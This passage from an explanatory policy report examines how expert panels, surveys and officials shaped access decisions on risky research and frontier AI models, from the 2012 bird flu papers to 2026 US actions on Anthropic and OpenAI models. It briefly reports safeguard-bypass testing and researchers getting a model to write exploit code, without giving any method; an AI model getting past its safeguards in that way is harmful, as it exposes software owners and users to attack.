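Secrecy weakens the best-supported remedy for conformity. An expert may believe that AI makes a virus much easier to produce but be unable to say which step, because the explanation would help an attacker or break a confidentiality agreement. If the organisers can circulate only averages, the panel gets the kind of feedback that, in the 1996 experiment, changed people's forecasts without making them more accurate. The other members also can't tell whether an extreme estimate rests on strong evidence or none.

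One solution is to hold the discussion among people with security clearance. They can share their reasons fully, but the panel is smaller, its members are more alike, and outsiders can't check its work. Another is to share where experts disagree without explaining how an attack would work. Two experts who put the risk at 0.1 and 10 per cent might find that they agree on every step except whether an attacker could obtain the materials. Morgan's interviews include a suitable exercise, in which experts sort cards naming the relevant factors, first by how strongly each affects the answer and then by how much uncertainty it adds. Jackson and colleagues call for tiered disclosure of risk models, which would let officials see details withheld from the public.

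It isn't clear whether edited reasons help as much as full ones. Organisers could test this on harmless questions whose answers they know, by giving one panel the full reasons, another an edited version and a third only the averages.

### Experts who work for the companies affected

Employees of AI companies often know things about a model that nobody else does, such as how often users get past its safeguards. They may also gain or lose money from the access rule under discussion. Including them therefore makes a panel better informed but less independent.

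The standing panel provides some reassurance. Its organisers compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, and only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8 per cent) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for five leading AI companies, and most questions were about AI's progress and effects. Employees might be less neutral about a rule that would stop their employer from selling or publishing a model.

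A difference in views between AI company employees and outsiders wouldn't prove bias. Some people may take a job at a company because they already share its view of open weights, and others may know something that outsiders don't. It makes sense for company staff to brief the panel and answer factual questions, while people without a financial stake judge the policies. Organisers can also publish the results with and without the employees. If 14 of 20 experts support a restriction and all five company employees are among them, support is 70 per cent with the employees and 60 per cent without. If consensus requires 70 per cent, the panel reaches it only when the employees are counted.

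### A checklist for readers

- How did the organisers find the experts, how many declined, and which regions and views are missing?
- Who paid for the study, and how many panellists work for companies that the answer would affect?
- What exactly did the question ask, and does the summary describe the same thing?
- Did the experts see a baseline or other people's answers before giving their own?
- Could they judge each measure separately, and could they answer "I don't know"?
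- Did they see one another's reasons or only averages, and what did secrecy keep out?
- How many left between rounds, and did their first answers differ from those of the people who stayed?
- Does the report show the individual answers, or at least how widely they were spread?

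## How has expert judgement entered real access decisions?

Two US decisions from before 2026 left a good public record of what outsiders advised and why. In one, a board of scientists voted on whether journals should print the details of a dangerous experiment. In the other, officials asked the public about open-weight AI models. The record of the 2026 decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is much thinner, and most of it comes from the companies or unnamed sources.

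### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside scientists and security specialists, to review both papers before publication. The board unanimously advised *Nature* and *Science* to publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

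The plan amounted to managed access to information, since the government meant to give the full details to scientists who needed them. When the board met again in March 2012, officials still had no working system for doing so. The board then reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The second vote, at 67 per cent, fell short of the 75 per cent agreement that many Delphi studies require for consensus.

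The board gave several reasons. The revised papers were clearer about the danger, and Fouchier explained that his virus was less lethal to ferrets than many readers had assumed. Members had received non-public information about the risks and benefits, heard that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and learned of a new federal policy for overseeing such research. Because all of this happened between the two votes, the result doesn't show which reason persuaded people. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that the organisers had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the outcome.

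The advice had no legal force, but the journals held the papers for months and published them only after the reversal, in May and June 2012.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 report on open weights

In his October 2023 order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, invited public comments early in 2024 and received more than 300. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published that July, concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. The agency advised the government to collect evidence, watch for signs of growing danger and be ready to act.

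Public comment is a loose way to consult experts. People choose whether to write in, nobody asks them all the same question, and officials decide which arguments to use. But anyone could compare the comments with the agency's reasoning. The recommendation to "monitor for now" also contained a value judgement, because when the evidence is inconclusive, it puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

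The US government did not restrict open weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended export controls to some model weights but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration then chose not to enforce the rule, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

### From Anthropic's own list to a presidential order

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a limited group of companies and institutions, and warned that it was too risky to distribute more widely. By June about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access through this programme, Project Glasswing (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic decided both how dangerous the model was and whom to trust with it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*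 describes AI companies' access rules as ad hoc and notes that some security researchers were unsure what kind of access they had.

The White House then began planning a role for itself. In late April, its officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and were considering a working group of officials and technology executives to design the oversight, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The industry's views may have affected at least one term of the executive order. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other partners got it, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allowed 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

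President Trump signed the order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The director must consult other officials and use a classified testing process. Developers may volunteer such models for early review and help the government choose the "trusted partners" who get them next. The order also states that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorises mandatory licensing.

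The order names the officials the NSA director must consult, but provides for no outside panel, survey or public comment. The tests cover only cyber capabilities. Most of the forecasts and ratings described in earlier sections concern biology, so they had no formal place in this process, even if officials had read them.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

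Experts had examined the safeguards before the launch. Anthropic reported that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. None had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The directive gave no details of the government's concern, and Anthropic said officials had supplied only verbal evidence.

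Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the trigger was work by researchers at Amazon, who had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including small and older ones, and all eight could do it. If those tests were fair, this bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders made the same argument. Nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration to reverse the directive, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In their letter, which SC Media summarised, they described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

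It isn't clear whether the letter changed anything. On 26 June the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, after talks that included a meeting between an Anthropic co-founder and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often. Anthropic also reported that testers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

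If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the government needed to suspend the model for 18 days. Officials may have had evidence they could not share. But the public knows CAISI's opinion only through the company CAISI was testing, and outsiders cannot tell whether Lutnick asked for that opinion before signing.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

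### GPT-5.6 and the reports of July

OpenAI announced on 26 June that it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request, after showing officials what the models could do. The group had around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). McNeal (2026) reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, citing The Information, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

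The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day. This time the government stepped in before the public launch instead of three days after it. It remains unclear what officials tested, which specialists they asked and what satisfied them. Saif Khan, a critic who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts it needed, and called the result an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. CAISI's testing shows that the government did have some specialists, but Khan's criticism is hard to rebut because the government has published no criteria.

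In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two unnamed people, that the White House was now choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Both accounts may be true, since officials could choose the early users without formally approving the release. But a company that had just seen Anthropic lose two products might see little practical difference.

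### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose the contents or say who had seen them. Officials went over the text with companies on 4 August. The public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were, or who the trusted partners were (Fortune, 2026).

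According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those abilities or risks. For the 30-day review, it calls for high-security storage, detailed logs and limits on employees' access to the models.

Because of the exclusion, the government formally reviews models whose developers can still withdraw access, but not models whose release is irreversible. There may be good reasons for this, including the benefits of open models and the difficulty of reviewing Chinese ones. If an expert panel recommended the exclusion, its advice has not been published. According to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview, and by September a coalition from both left and right was asking for publication.

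On 13 October the framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covers, who has access to the text, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. As far as is publicly known, this has not changed.

### What forecasters had expected

Just before the directive, between 19 May and 10 June, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel on when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of such a restriction by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50 per cent by 2030.

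The directive came two days after the survey closed, but the institute did not count it because the question asked about restrictions on an initial release, and Anthropic had already released both models on 9 June. If the Commerce Department had sent the same letter four days earlier, it might have counted. This reading is strict but sensible, since forecasters need to know in advance what they are predicting. The 50 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance of any government restriction on access.

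GPT-5.6 is harder to classify because the government's request did limit the initial release. The institute planned to watch whether this and similar actions met its criteria, which depends largely on whether a company that agrees to a request has been "restricted". If the case counts, the event came far sooner than the panel expected. A 25 per cent chance spread evenly from 10 June 2026 to the end of 2028 gives only about a 0.5 per cent chance for the first 16 days. One early event wouldn't prove the forecast was bad.

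The forecasters' reasons are more useful here than their median. Those who expected early action saw Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos as a sign that models had become dangerous enough for governments to act, and thought the EU's new powers, due in August, might be used first. Those who expected later action argued that voluntary restraint would replace state action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after release. Each side was partly right, because the government acted early, but after release in one case and through a voluntary arrangement in the other.

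### Can the government check what companies tell it?

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, which had published the 2023 access matrix, released a survey of 111 national security experts, including current and former officials, military officers and technical specialists. The institute collected their confidential answers between 30 April and 15 July, so some replied before the directive and some after. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, supported the project.

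Respondents thought the government could do little to verify what AI companies say their models can do. They blamed years of underinvestment in testing, a lack of independent evaluation and the absence of reliable benchmarks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They also worried that officials depend so much on the industry's expertise that companies could shape the rules to suit themselves.

The June episode fits this description quite well. One company's report prompted the directive, and the company targeted by the directive supplied most of the public evidence against it. CAISI's tests are a partial exception and suggest the government can check at least some claims when it has access and time. The respondents were not necessarily close to that work, since only 9 per cent had worked at the Commerce Department, compared with 47 per cent at the Defense Department.

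The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* also recorded both how likely respondents thought an AI catastrophe was and what likelihood they would accept, which few surveys do. Of those who answered both questions, 61 per cent put the risk at or above their own limit. This comparison is more useful to a minister than either answer alone, because it shows how many experts find the risk unacceptable by their own standards.

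Respondents agreed less about what to do. In the cybersecurity part, 93 per cent wanted some regulatory standard, but 36 per cent preferred a mix of federal and sector rules, 31 per cent preferred rules for each sector and 26 per cent preferred federal rules across all sectors. The survey also found that 57 per cent expected AI to favour attackers in the near term, whereas the security leaders who defended Fable 5 stressed its value to defenders. A government that heard only from those leaders would have missed how common the more worried view is.

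### Quick officials and slow panels

| Process | Time taken | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|
| Flu board's second review (2012) | A two-day meeting | Votes and reasons |
| Commerce Department report (2024) | Nine months from the order | Comments and full reasoning |
| Directive to Anthropic (2026) | Three days after launch | Mostly the company's account |
| Survey of 111 experts (2026) | About eight months from first draft | Combined answers and some quotations |

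Speed is the main advantage of leaving a decision to a few officials. If the Amazon report had revealed a serious weakness, an eight-month survey would have been too slow to help. Officials can also see classified intelligence and call a company's engineers into a meeting the same day.

A quick suspension can be reasonable even if the alarm later proves false. Suppose a serious bypass would cause $100 million of damage a day, and suspending the model costs its users $2 million a day. If officials see a 5 per cent chance that a reported bypass is serious, each day of suspension prevents $5 million of expected damage, which is more than it costs. If a few days of testing lower the chance to 1 per cent, suspension prevents only $1 million of expected damage a day and should end. On this reasoning, the first days of the June suspension are easier to defend than the last. For open-weight models,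 any such hold would have to come before release.

A small closed group mostly loses the chance to find its own mistakes. Outsiders could not tell Lutnick's staff that weaker models could do the same thing until after the suspension had begun. Without recorded estimates, nobody can later check whether the officials were overconfident, and the next company can't learn what would satisfy them. Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to rule out. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also written by Conner, gives the example of a government that secretly names one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the present rules would not reveal it if it had.

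A published panel has weaknesses that matter more in an emergency. It needs a clear question, but officials may not know what to ask in the first hours. Its members may lack clearance to see the evidence. They can also be slow to notice that events have made the question's wording out of date, as happened with the forecast about initial releases.

Decision-makers can, to some extent, keep information secret and still publish their reasons. The flu board used non-public information but disclosed its votes. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the government's detailed tests classified while publishing a simpler capability or computing threshold, so that developers at least know whether they face review. RUSI points out that a published law lets the EU's AI Office demand access to models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them.

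Not all the critics want the government to lose the power it used in June. Anthropic accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, and the Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power with mandatory disclosure and court review. Under such a law, officials could suspend a hosted model the same day, then have a fixed period to submit the evidence to independent testers and publish the testers' response.
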